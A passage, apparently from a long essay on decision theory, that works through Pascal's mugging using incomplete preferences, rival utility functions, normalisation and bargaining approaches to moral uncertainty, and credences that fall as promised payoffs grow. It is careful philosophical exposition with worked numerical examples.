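| As B grows without end | Approaches 100 | Approaches 99 |

The net value runs from about −1 to +99 days. Neither option beats the other on every function, so Pascal has no preference between them.

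The functions agree about many other offers. Each of them flattens as the payoff grows, so none favours a gamble whose expected number of days is less than what Pascal gives up. This rules out the mugger's early offers, such as ten times the value of the wallet at a probability of 1 in 1,000. With Pascal's credence at 10⁻¹⁶, every function favours keeping the wallet until the promise reaches about 10¹⁶ days. Above that, the functions disagree, and no larger promise can restore agreement, because under the function with B = 10⁶ the promise is never worth more than 10⁻¹⁰ of a day.

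With a single utility function, the promise would also have a certainty equivalent, which is the sure payoff that Pascal likes exactly as much. Rudloff and Ulus point out that with incomplete preferences there may be no such payoff, and they replace it with a pair of bounds. For the mugger's promise, the lower bound is 10⁻¹⁰ of a day, or about nine microseconds, and the upper bound is 100 days. Whichever function we use, Pascal should give up anything less than the lower bound for the promise, but he should not give up 100 days or more. He has no settled preference about giving up amounts in between.

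### How imprecision grows with the prize

Even modest vagueness becomes large in absolute terms when the prize is vast. Suppose Pascal's utility is linear, but it is indeterminate whether each promised day is worth half a Util or a whole one. The prize's expected value is then anywhere from 50 to 100 days, and the width of this range is fifty times the price. With the same vagueness, a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten days would have an expected value from 0.005 to 0.01 days, and the width of that range is only 1/200 of the price.

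This kind of vagueness doesn't change Pascal's decision about the wallet, but it matters when he has a better use for the money. Suppose a doctor offers him 60 extra days of ordinary life, for certain, at the same price. If the mugger's promise were worth exactly 100 days, Pascal would choose the promise. With a range from 50 to 100 days, he has no preference. He still has none if the doctor offers 90 days, even though the extra 30 days are worth thirty times what is in his wallet. If the mugger multiplies his promise by a thousand, the range becomes 50,000 days wide, and even an improvement of more than a century can leave Pascal without a preference.

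The problem can spread to choices that don't involve a mugger. Suppose one of Pascal's two routes home is better by a tenth of a happy day, and the other has a 10⁻¹⁷ higher chance of leading to 10¹⁸ happy days. If his set contains functions with limits both below and above 10¹⁶, he has no preference between the routes. Almost any two acts might differ by this much in their chance of a vast payoff. Unless we have grounds for ignoring such differences or treating the chances as equal, a set with no highest limit could leave him without a preference about anything.

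Population ethics gives a more extreme example. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) uses sets of utility functions to derive a form of utilitarianism with a set of critical levels instead of one. If the levels run from 0 to 15, creating 3^^^^3 short lives worth 10 each is a vast gain at the lowest level and a vast loss at the highest. No consideration of ordinary size could make either creating or not creating these lives better at every level.

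### Three rules for choosing

Pascal has to do something with his wallet even if he has no preference. Here are three rules that he could follow:

- Choose any undominated option, meaning one that no other available option beats on every function.
- Choose any option that is best on at least one function.
- Choose the option with the best worst case, where an option's worst case is the lowest expected utility that it has on any function.

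The table shows what Pascal should do under each utility function when the mugger makes his promise. It also covers a threat of 10¹⁸ days of misery if Pascal refuses, again with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, assuming his utility levels off for misery as it does for happiness.

| Rule | The promise | The threat |
|---|---|---|
| Any undominated option | May pay or keep | May pay or keep |
| Any option best on some function | May pay or keep | May pay or keep |
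| Best worst case | Must keep | Must pay |

The first two rules can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose the mugger also offers half the chance of the prize for 0.6 days. If the full promise is worth P days on some function, then paying in full has a net value of P − 1, the smaller deal has a net value of P/2 − 0.6, and keeping the wallet has a net value of 0. The smaller deal beats keeping the wallet if P is above 1.2, and it beats paying in full if P is below 0.8. It is therefore undominated but never the best of the three.

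The second rule seems right to forbid the smaller deal, because Pascal could instead toss a coin to decide whether to pay in full. That would give him the same half chance for an average of half a day, which is better by a tenth of a day on every function.

To apply the second rule, we have to check the functions in the middle of the set as well as those at the ends. If the smaller deal meant giving up only a tenth of a day, it would be the best option when P is between 0.2 and 1.8. Someone who looked only at the extremes, where P is close to 0 or 100, would wrongly exclude it.

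Of the three rules, only the worst-case rule requires Pascal to keep his wallet. The lowest expected utility of paying is 10⁻¹⁰, while keeping the wallet is worth about 1 on every function. But if the mugger makes a threat, the worst case comes from the functions with the highest limits, on which refusing has an expected loss of nearly 100 days, so Pascal must pay. Because the set has no highest limit, a mugger who makes the threat large enough can demand any price.

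The worst-case rule also compares numbers across functions, so it needs a common scale. So far one happy day has been worth about 1 on every function. If we rescale the functions to give 10¹⁸ days a utility of 1, the promise is worth 10⁻¹⁶ on all of them, and the worst case for keeping the wallet is about 10⁻¹⁸. Under the rule, Pascal should then pay, although his preferences haven't changed. We can avoid this by first finding, for each function, the sure number of days worth as much as the gamble, and then taking the worst case. The cautious expected utility model works this way, and Leonetti notes that it can be derived from the representation of Dubra and colleagues. Under this model, the promise is worth about nine microseconds, so Pascal keeps his wallet, but he still gives in to the threat.

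The second rule is the most defensible for Pascal. It lets him refuse without claiming to know where his utility levels off, but it doesn't show that paying is a mistake. To show that, an analyst would have to exclude every function with a limit above about 10¹⁶. The lowest limit in the set hardly matters, since raising it from 10⁶ to 10¹⁵ gives the same verdict. People who disagree about the mugging are therefore likely to disagree about which high limits belong in the set.

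### Improvements that fail to break a tie

Pascal needn't be irrational if he still has no preference after finding another livre in his wallet. He would be if he had started out indifferent, but someone torn between two careers needn't choose one because it offers slightly higher pay. Lederman says that people who defend incomplete preferences typically expect a large enough improvement to settle such choices. A large enough improvement to the wallet would settle Pascal's, since he would keep it if it were worth 100 days. But no increase in the promise would make him prefer to pay, because his set includes functions with low limits. Incomplete preferences don't have this feature in general.

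*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raises a harder problem, in which the person doesn't know which of two options has been improved. Suppose one of two boxes contains the mugger's written promise and the other contains a purse worth one happy day. A fair coin toss determined which went in which box, and Pascal didn't see the result. Someone then adds a livre, worth a tenth of a happy day, to the left-hand box.

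Depending on how the coin landed, the left-hand box holds either the promise and a livre or the purse and a livre, and the right-hand box holds the other item. Pascal can't rank the contents of the two boxes in either case, so however the coin landed, he doesn't prefer what is in the left-hand box. Yet the left-hand box gives him the same chances of getting the promise or the purse as the right-hand box does, plus a livre.

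A set of utility functions favours taking the livre. On a function that values the promise at P, the right-hand box is worth (P + 1)/2 and the left-hand box is worth a tenth more, so the left-hand box is better on every function. Pascal knows he would have no preference for the left-hand box if he looked inside both, but he would have none for the right-hand box either, so this gives him no reason to leave the livre behind. *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from the same puzzle and argues that no decision theory for people with such preferences can jointly satisfy a few independently plausible constraints.

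### Lederman's Hard Game

Someone now offers Mira a coin toss that Lederman calls the Hard Game. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She wouldn't prefer either result to what she has. But her average gain from the game is one matchstick and one marble, which she would certainly accept as a gift.

Suppose each function in her set gives one fixed positive value to every matchstick and another to every marble. The Hard Game then has a positive expected value on every function, so she should prefer it to what she has. That preference violates what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that a person should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second. If she likes neither result better than what she has, and doesn't value coin tosses in themselves,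 it is hard to see why she would prefer the game.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that rejecting sets of utility functions isn't enough to avoid the problem. The argument needs only the independence axiom and the assumption that Mira is neutral about gambles involving matchsticks alone or marbles alone:

1. She is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true of marbles.
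2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die that gives her four matchsticks, takes four matchsticks, gives her four marbles or takes four marbles.
3. We improve the die by giving her four marbles whenever it takes four matchsticks, and four matchsticks whenever it takes four marbles. She now prefers the die to what she has.
4. Two faces of the improved die give her four marbles, and either take four matchsticks or leave them alone. Together they are as good as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks for certain. The other two faces are as good as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.
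5. By independence, the improved die is therefore as good as the Hard Game, so she must prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence. He proves that a theory of this kind is consistent, but he hasn't found a simple formula for it. It also has the strange consequence that Mira can be indifferent between what she has and each of the gambles in step 1, but not between what she has and the die that combines them. He accepts that others may instead give up Negative Dominance or conclude that rational preferences must be complete.

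Sets of utility functions don't always violate Negative Dominance. We could add a function to Mira's set that gives 1 to any outcome in which she has at least as many of both goods as she has now, and 0 to any other. On this function, the Hard Game is worth 0 and not playing is worth 1, so she no longer prefers the game. But she is also no longer neutral about gambles with matchsticks alone, and neutrality seems perfectly reasonable for small numbers of them.

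Pascal doesn't face this problem, because Lederman's result depends on outcomes that a person can't rank. His outcomes are all numbers of happy days, and every function in his set rises with the number of days. If every prize in one gamble is at least as large as every prize in another, no function gives the second gamble a higher expected utility.

He can still prefer a mixture of two deals when he prefers neither deal to what he has. Suppose he already holds the mugger's promise, and can either give up one day to double his chance of the prize or give up the promise to gain two days. He can't rank either deal against doing nothing. But if he tosses a coin to choose between them, his overall chance of the prize stays the same and he gains half a day on average, so he should prefer the coin toss on every function. This conflicts with a stronger principle proposed by Paola Manzini and Marco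 Mariotti, on which mixing pairs of gambles that a person can't rank never produces a preference.

Anyone who must weigh their own happy days against strangers' lives is in a position more like Mira's. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) combines Negative Dominance with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many forms of incompleteness, in morality as well as in self-interest. A moral theorist who uses a set of functions for Yudkowsky's threat may therefore have to give up one of these principles.

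### Losing by steps

Incomplete preferences can also lead to losses over a series of choices. Suppose Pascal's wallet contains an extra livre, so it is worth 1.1 happy days. He exchanges it for the mugger's promise, which the first two rules permit. The mugger then offers to return the wallet, minus the extra livre, if Pascal gives up the promise. The rules permit this exchange too, but according to every utility function in the set, Pascal ends up worse off than he started. Someone following the worst-case rule would avoid this loss by refusing the first exchange.

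One solution is to apply the rules to whole plans. Making both exchanges is worse on every function than making neither, so the first two rules forbid that plan. The LessWrong discussion *why not subagents* considers a policy called the Caprice Rule, under which an agent can prefer one option to another while having no preference between either and a third. The discussion concludes that such an agent can avoid this kind of loss only if it takes later choices into account.

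Looking ahead won't help Pascal if the second offer is a surprise. He must then remember what he gave up and refuse any trade that would leave him with something worse. Someone who received the promise as a gift could sell it for the lighter wallet, but Pascal couldn't, even though they now have the same options. This dependence on the past is odd, and it may look like the sunk cost fallacy.

In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley discusses a similar puzzle about choosing between a scuba diving holiday and a safari. He argues that people with incomplete preferences can still choose rationally over time, and he thinks the relationship between what we prefer and what we may rationally choose is subtler than decision theorists usually assume. Pascal is at least better placed than the dying woman would be if she gave up transitivity. She would have to act against her preferences to stop trading with the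 devil, whereas Pascal only has to turn down an exchange he never preferred.

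## Weighing rival utility functions

When we rank options by the agreement of a whole set of utility functions, we ignore how plausible each function is. That is reasonable if Pascal's values are indeterminate. But he may believe that there is a right answer about how much a quadrillion extra days would matter, and that he doesn't know it. Perhaps he is 90% confident that further days eventually add almost nothing and 10% confident that each adds as much as the last. He then has a credence in each function, and it is natural to treat his uncertainty about which is right in the same way as his uncertainty about whether the mugger is honest.

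### Expected choiceworthiness

Philosophers have developed this approach mainly for moral theories. They use the word choiceworthiness for the net strength of a person's reasons to choose an option. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she multiplies an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the highest total:

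EC(A) = c₁v₁(A) + c₂v₂(A) + …

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) defends the rule at book length. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) compares it with simpler rules, using the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, under which she should order the pork pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a version that counts pigs but not clams, which favours linguine with clams, and 10% in a version that counts all animals, which favours lentil curry. Her remaining 20% is in a view that always forbids eating pork.

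If Kira follows the theory she finds most plausible, she orders the pie. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she probably orders the curry, because eating the other dishes is seriously wrong under the theories that forbid it, while choosing the curry means giving up only a little pleasure.

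The "probably" is there because nobody has said how a broken prohibition compares with a less enjoyable meal. The formula adds numbers from different theories, so it needs a rule for putting them on one scale, called a normalisation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the average. If we scale the theories to match in worlds with one person, the total view has by far the larger stakes in a world of billions, and it determines almost every decision even when we give it a low credence. If we scale them to match in worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every decision instead.

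### How the scale decides Pascal's case

Suppose Pascal has credence c in the linear function and 1 − c in the limited-growth function with B at 10⁶ days. If one happy day counts as 1 on both, paying the mugger has a net value of 99 on the linear function and about −1 on the other. Its expected value is

99c − (1 − c) = 100c − 1,

so Pascal should pay if c is above 1%. Larger promises lower the threshold, and one of 10³⁰ days lowers it to 1 in 100 trillion. No positive credence in the linear function is small enough to protect him from every promise.

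Now suppose that the largest prize on offer, 10¹⁸ days, counts as 1 on both functions. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of it is then worth 10⁻¹⁶ on both. One day is worth 10⁻¹⁸ on the linear function, but 10⁻⁶ on the limited-growth function, where the prize is worth only a million days. Pascal should pay if

c × (10⁻¹⁶ − 10⁻¹⁸) > (1 − c) × (10⁻⁶ − 10⁻¹⁶),

which requires c to be above about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. He would have to be more confident of the linear function than he is of his own name. A larger promise hardly helps the mugger, because the new prize also counts as 1.

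The same credences and the same two functions can therefore support either answer. Other scales give thresholds in between:

| Payoff that counts the same on both functions | Pascal pays if c is above |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% |
| 30,000 days | 1.01% |
| 10⁶ days | 1.6% |
| 10⁸ days | 50% |
| 10¹² days | 99.99% |
| 10¹⁸ days | 99.99999999% |

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility doesn't fix the unit of either function, so neither function determines which row to use. A fair argument for the top of the table is that the two functions nearly coincide over a human lifetime. If they are rival accounts of how the value of days continues beyond that, it would be odd to say that they differ on how much tomorrow matters. The main argument for the lower rows is that, in the upper rows, Pascal's least plausible function determines his choice.

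### The two-envelope problem

Uncertainty about an exchange rate can also produce an apparent contradiction. Suppose one being's welfare is equally likely to be worth 0.01 or 100 times another's. On average, it is worth 50.005 times as much. But the other being's welfare is then worth either 100 or 0.01 times the first's, which also averages 50.005, so each seems to matter about fifty times as much as the other. This is called the two envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other and a similar calculation seems to favour swapping whichever one you hold.

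In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik imagines that we can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. He assumes, using an outdated estimate, that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. We give equal credence to counting every animal equally and to counting animals in proportion to their neurons. If the unit is the value of helping the human, helping the elephants is worth 2 on the first view and ½ on the second. The average is 1.25, so we should help the elephants. If the unit is instead the value of helping both elephants, helping the human is worth ½ on the first view and 2 on the second. The average is again 1.25, so we should help the human.

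Tomasik says this problem can be solved when the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose we care only about the rate at which neurons fire in certain parts of the brain, and we have measured this in humans but not in elephants. The human then scores 1, the two elephants together score either ½ or 2, and the elephants' expected score is 1.25. We can't reverse the argument, because the human's score is 1 in both cases. If the uncertainty is about what to value, however, the two utility functions have no shared unit, so we can multiply all the values on the neuron-counting function by 1,000. Helping the human then has an expected value of 500.5, and helping the elephants has an expected value of 251.

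Pascal has the same problem. Suppose c is one half. If we measure value in days, the prize is worth 10¹⁸ on one function and 10⁶ on the other, which averages 5 × 10¹⁷ days. If we measure value in prizes instead, a day is worth 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻⁶, which averages 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the prize is worth only two million days. The 10⁻¹⁶ chance of getting the prize from the mugger is therefore worth 50 days by the first calculation and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a day by the second.

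Some later writers propose fixing the unit at something we know from our own experience. A person who has stubbed her toe knows how bad that is, so she can hold its value constant and average over the possible values of an insect's pain relative to it. One objection is that an alien reasoning from its own pain could reach the opposite verdict about the same choice. A defender can reply that the person and the alien have different evidence, since each has felt only one kind of pain. In Pascal's case, the proposal fixes the value of a happy day, which he has experienced. This gives him a principled scale, but it favours the top row of the table, which implies that he should pay the mugger.

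Another proposal is to use the median exchange rate instead of the average. Reversing the units inverts every rate, but the same one stays in the middle, so the contradiction disappears. If Pascal has only 10% credence in the linear function, the median value of the promise is 10⁻¹⁰ of a day, however many days the mugger adds. But the median doesn't reflect how much is at stake on the functions at either end, and the reason for using expected choiceworthiness was to take those stakes into account.

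### Why any credence in recklessness is enough

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no fixed choice of scale will stop Pascal from handing over his wallet. They assume that a person's preferences, and each theory in which she has some credence, rank gambles by expected utility. They also assume that she respects agreement among the theories. If every theory ranks A at least as high as B, she doesn't prefer B, and if at least one of them also ranks A strictly higher, she prefers A.

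Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people, then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight positive. If one of these functions has no upper limit, the sum has none either, unless another theory's function cancels it exactly. She must therefore be reckless. Reducing the weight on the reckless theory, even to one in a googol, only increases the payoff the mugger has to promise.

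For example, suppose Pascal has equal credence in his two functions and permanently assigns 10¹⁸ days a utility of 1 on both. This scale was extremely unfavourable to the mugger, but a promise of more than 10²⁸ days is now enough. Pascal could avoid this by rescaling whenever he hears a larger offer, but then his choices would no longer come from a single utility function, as the argument assumes they do.

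Philosophers had already noticed that theories with high stakes can swamp the others. Beckstead and Thomas's argument goes further because it doesn't assume that we can compare stakes between theories, or even that the weights reflect the person's credences. They think the drawbacks of timid theories make it hard to deny that we should have some credence in reckless ones. Someone who wants to avoid the conclusion can ignore theories in which she has little credence when forming her preferences. She can also deny, as Brian Weatherson does, that there are interesting norms about how to respond to moral uncertainty, or hold that many options are incomparable, which leaves large gaps in her preferences.

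### Giving each theory an equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a scale on which theories with equal credence have equal influence over a person's decisions. Ted Lockhart's older proposal gives the best option a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0 on every theory. They object to it with the case of Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. She can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. The ban divides nearly all options into permitted and forbidden ones, so the lie scores close to 0 on that theory, about as low as ten billion lives of agony on the other. Lockhart's rule would require Sophie to tell the truth even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%. The rule also fails for any function that has no largest value, such as Pascal's linear one.

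Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to divide each theory's values by their standard deviation, so that every theory has the same variance. One of their arguments is geometrical and can be shown by plotting each theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives to two options. Theories that value the options equally lie on a diagonal line and have no effect on the decision. A theory's influence grows with its distance from that line, which is proportional to the standard deviation of its values. Giving theories equal influence therefore requires giving them equal variance, although other ways of measuring distance support other rules, including Lockhart's. Their second argument considers how much a person's choices improve, by a theory's own measure, when the person's credence in that theory rises slightly. Of the methods they consider, only variance normalisation makes this improvement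 the same for every theory.

The result depends on which options we include. If we include only paying and keeping the wallet, equal variance makes the gap between them the same size on both functions, and Pascal should pay if c is above 50%. Now suppose he could also jump into the Seine, which would lose him about 10,000 days on either function. This loss accounts for nearly all the variance on both, so a day ends up with the same value on each, and the threshold falls to 1%. Adding an option he would never take can therefore change whether he should pay. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on this work, notes that no normalisation that respects agreement among theories can avoid such effects unless one theory dictates the result.

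Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would avoid using a separate scale for each decision, because this can lead a person to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. They recommend one scale for all the options she might ever face, with each option weighted by how probable she thought it was before she had any evidence. They admit that this is hard to use, but say they are looking for the correct standard rather than a convenient procedure.

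For Pascal, this makes the answer depend on how likely he thought he was ever to face options with vast payoffs. Suppose the ordinary options in his life have a standard deviation of 1,000 days, and he gave a probability of one in a million to options worth 10¹² days. The linear function's standard deviation is then about 10⁹ and the limited-growth function's is about 1,400, so he should pay the mugger only if c is above about 99.99%. But this scale is fixed, so Beckstead and Thomas's argument applies to it. If c is one half, a promise of 10²² days is enough to make him pay. And if he thought vast payoffs likely enough to give the linear function infinite variance, there would be no such scale.

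### Following the favourite

A person who follows her favourite theory acts on the one she has the most credence in and ignores the rest. This requires no common scale, and a 10% credence in the linear function has no effect if a single rival theory has the other 90%. But the result depends on how we count theories, as Newberry and Ord explain. Suppose Pascal's other 90% is spread equally over eighteen limited-growth functions with different limits, all far below 10¹⁶ days. He has 5% credence in each, so the linear function is his favourite, and he hands over his wallet although he is 90% confident that he should keep it. If we count the eighteen functions as one theory, he keeps his wallet.

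Pascal can avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is to keep the wallet however we count. But neither rule accounts for stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone with 51% credence in a theory on which A is slightly better than B, and 49% in a theory on which A is enormously worse. Under both rules, she should choose A. Most people would want to give the second theory some weight, but it is hard to do so without also letting a theory with a credence of one in a trillion determine the choice.

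### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that we imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates trade votes and propose compromises, and we do what they decide. In a version described in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* and also adopted by Newberry and Ord, the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so a lottery can't select something almost everyone opposed.

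A theory's delegates can't gain seats by claiming that everything is at stake. They can only bargain, conceding some issues to get their way on the ones they care about most. This works well for Kira, whose theories rank many options differently, but less well for Pascal. Suppose his parliament has 10 linear delegates and 90 limited-growth delegates. The linear delegates would give up almost anything to pay the mugger, but the two functions rank the options the same way in nearly every ordinary choice, so the linear delegates have little to offer in exchange for votes. The other 90 vote to keep the wallet, the same result as under a simple majority.

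Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament's choices can be cyclic. If a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. They regard this as nearly unavoidable if a parliament is to resist swamping, because of Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma. Taking decisions one at a time can also produce a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other available series. The delegates could avoid this by settling every decision in a lifetime at once, but nobody could work out what they would agree to.

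### Bargaining without votes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the negotiation precise by using a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. It starts from a disagreement point, which says how well each theory does if there is no deal. For each possible agreement, we take each theory's gain over that point, raise it to the power of our credence in the theory, and multiply the results. With two theories, we choose the agreement A that maximises

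(v₁(A) − d₁)^c₁ × (v₂(A) − d₂)^c₂.

If we multiply all of one theory's values by 1,000, every product grows by the same factor, so the best agreement stays the same and we don't need a common scale.

The possible agreements include lotteries. Suppose the disagreement point gives each function its worst available result. For the linear function, that is keeping the wallet, and for the other, it is paying. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that with only two options, Pascal should then choose each with probability equal to his credence in the theory that favours it. If c is 10%, he pays with probability 10%, whether the mugger promises 10¹⁸ days or 3^^^3.

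If the disagreement point is instead what happens when Pascal does nothing, he keeps his wallet. The limited-growth function then ranks any chance of paying below having no deal, so no agreement is possible. People who bargain usually know what will happen if the talks fail, but theories don't really bargain, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories disagreed. The bargaining approach avoids choosing a scale only by choosing a disagreement point, and this choice also decides the case.

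Bargaining works better when a compromise is available. Suppose the mugger also offers half the chance of the prize for a tenth of a day, and the disagreement point is again the worst result for each function. This smaller deal gives the linear function about half of its greatest possible gain and the limited-growth function 90% of its greatest possible gain. The Nash solution selects the smaller deal for any c between about 10% and 50%. If the functions are matched on one day, maximizing expected choiceworthiness instead means paying in full for any c above about 2%.

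Because Nash's formula multiplies gains instead of adding them, Pascal's choices don't maximise the expected value of any one utility function. He therefore escapes Beckstead and Thomas's argument while still respecting agreement among the theories. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which each theory receives a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it. With a credence of one tenth, the linear function would get one of Pascal's ten livres. Tomasik also prefers to let rival views bargain and divide a budget for good causes. This suits someone deciding where to donate, but it helps Pascal less if the mugger won't accept only part of his money.

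### Deals between possible universes

Wei Dai pointed out a surprising consequence of such bargaining in a 2014 LessWrong post about astronomical waste, the value lost when the universe's resources go unused. Dai imagines two people who think the universe is equally likely to support at least 3^^^3 computations or only 10¹²⁰. Tom is a total utilitarian and Eve is an egoist. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve his entire wealth of $1 million, and if it turns out to be large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom accepts these terms because extra money would do so much more good in a large universe.

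Delegates in a moral parliament would presumably make similar deals. Those who care about astronomical waste would trade their votes in a small universe for votes in a large one. Our best current guess is that the universe is small in this sense, so they would have no votes left here. Under expected choiceworthiness, the theory with the largest stakes tends to control our decisions. In Dai's parliament, those large stakes would lead the theory's delegates to give up control here in exchange for influence where the stakes are larger still.

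Dai still cared about astronomical waste and wasn't sure whether to act as though the delegates had made this deal. It is strange to give up a concern because of a bargain that an imaginary parliament might have struck. But if we forbid the delegates to make such trades, we may choose a plan that they all think is worse than another available one. In a 2018 follow-up, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and suggests that they could instead look for ways to affect universes much larger than ours.

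## Setting the probability of a vast payoff

Nearly every calculation about Bostrom's mugger so far has used a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which Pascal named before he knew what the mugger would promise. If Pascal's credence falls fast enough as the promised payoff grows, he can keep his wallet even with a linear utility function. It is hard to say how fast it must fall, and to justify the fall by something other than his wish to keep the wallet.

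### A credence named before the promise

When Bostrom's mugger asks how likely he is to keep "any promise", the question has two readings.

On one reading, Pascal's answer is an average over the promises he might hear. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that the mugger will promise one extra day, which he would believe with credence 10⁻¹⁴, and a 99% chance that the mugger will promise 10¹⁸ days, which he would believe with credence 10⁻²². The average is almost exactly 10⁻¹⁶. But once the mugger names 10¹⁸ days, Pascal's credence should be 10⁻²², and the promise is worth only 0.0001 of a day. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 LessWrong post, illustrates this with a card trick. You might think there is a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that a mugger has magic and will keep any promise he makes. If he then promises an easy card trick, your credence that he will perform it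 should be more like 0.8.

On the other reading, 10⁻¹⁶ is Pascal's credence in a single hypothesis, that the mugger can and will deliver any finite amount. The post's author reads it this way and, because the same magic would produce one day or a quadrillion, rejects the philosopher Peter Baumann's suggestion that credence should fall as the promise grows. But Pascal can still ask why unlimited power deserves a credence as high as 10⁻¹⁶. The pale face and black clothes that the mugger offers as signs of magic hardly distinguish someone who can add 10¹⁸ days to a life from someone who can add at most 10¹².

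### Hiller and Hasan's dialogue

Hiller and Hasan (2023) rewrite the conversation from this question onwards in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. Their Pascal first refuses to give a single probability and offers a range, from 1 in 10 quadrillion down to just above zero. When the mugger asks for a definite lower limit, Pascal replies that this is like a contest to name the higher number, which the second player always wins. He will give odds on a reward only after hearing what it is.

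The mugger then asks for a rule that covers every reward in advance. Pascal says that if the mugger promises x days of bliss, the probability of getting them is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

For a promise of one day, this probability is about 1 in a billion. For larger promises it falls almost as fast as the reward grows, so the expected gain never reaches a millionth of a day. To value the deal before hearing the promise, Pascal also needs the probability that each promise will be made, and he picks 1/2ˣ for a promise of x days. The deal is then worth about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of a day.

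Now the mugger's Boss arrives. She guarantees that whenever the mugger promises x days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently promise Pascal the same. The 2ˣ colleagues cancel the 1/2ˣ in Pascal's sum, and what remains is

1/(10⁶ × 1,001) + 2/(10⁶ × 1,002) + 3/(10⁶ × 1,003) + …

The terms rise towards a millionth of a day instead of shrinking, so the total has no limit. Pascal gives the Boss's story a credence of 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, which divides every term by 10¹⁸. The total then takes about 10²⁴ terms to reach one day, but it still grows without limit.

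Pascal responds by replacing x in his rule with 2ˣ. Even with the colleagues included, the deal is now worth only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of a day. The mugger calls this ad hoc and hints that the Boss has further powers. If she brought 4ˣ colleagues instead of 2ˣ, for example, the sum would diverge again. Pascal concludes that he has four options, all of them bad:

- He can give a credence that never falls below some positive number. A large enough promise then wins his wallet.
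- He can let his credence fall only as fast as the rewards grow. He then faces something like the St Petersburg game, which anyone can offer him at any time.
- He can let it fall much faster, and change the rule whenever the Boss adds something. He has no independent reason for any of these rules.
- He can refuse to give any rule. He must then explain why he is willing to give probabilities for anything else.

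The third option is better than the dialogue suggests. Pascal gets new information when he learns about the Boss, so he can reasonably revise his credence. He could also avoid most of the revisions by stating his credences about the total number of days he will receive, from anyone. Those credences would already account for extra muggers. He would still need a reason to choose one rule over another.

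### When the sum converges

For a single named promise, Pascal only has to compare probability times utility with the value of his wallet. To evaluate everything that might follow from an act, he has to add up these products over all possible payoffs:

p(x₁)u(x₁) + p(x₂)u(x₂) + …

The sum must converge, which means that the running total settles on a finite number. Probability therefore has to shrink faster than utility grows, by a large enough margin that the infinitely many products of probability and utility have a finite total.

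Suppose Pascal's utility is linear in days and he gives a total credence of 10⁻¹⁶ to receiving some extra days. If he divides this credence among the possible numbers of days in proportion to 1/n², one day gets 61% of it and 10¹⁸ days gets less than one part in 10³⁶. His expected number of extra days is still infinite, even though this division looks extremely sceptical. Given that he receives something, a payoff of n days contributes 0.61/n to the expected number, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. Payoffs of up to a million days contribute about 8.7 days, and every further factor of ten adds another 1.4.

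If he divides the credence among payoffs of n days in proportion to 1/n³, the sum for the expected payoff converges. The expected number of days, given that he receives something, is 1.37, and all payoffs above a million days together contribute less than a millionth of a day. The probability that he receives anything is 10⁻¹⁶, so the whole prospect is worth far less than the wallet.

A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which requires probability times utility to stay below some limit for all events. Another commenter objects that if the limit is worth twenty happy years, muggers can take nearly everything you own. A stronger version requires the product to approach zero as utility grows, but the 1/n² prior satisfies this requirement and the expected utility sum still diverges.

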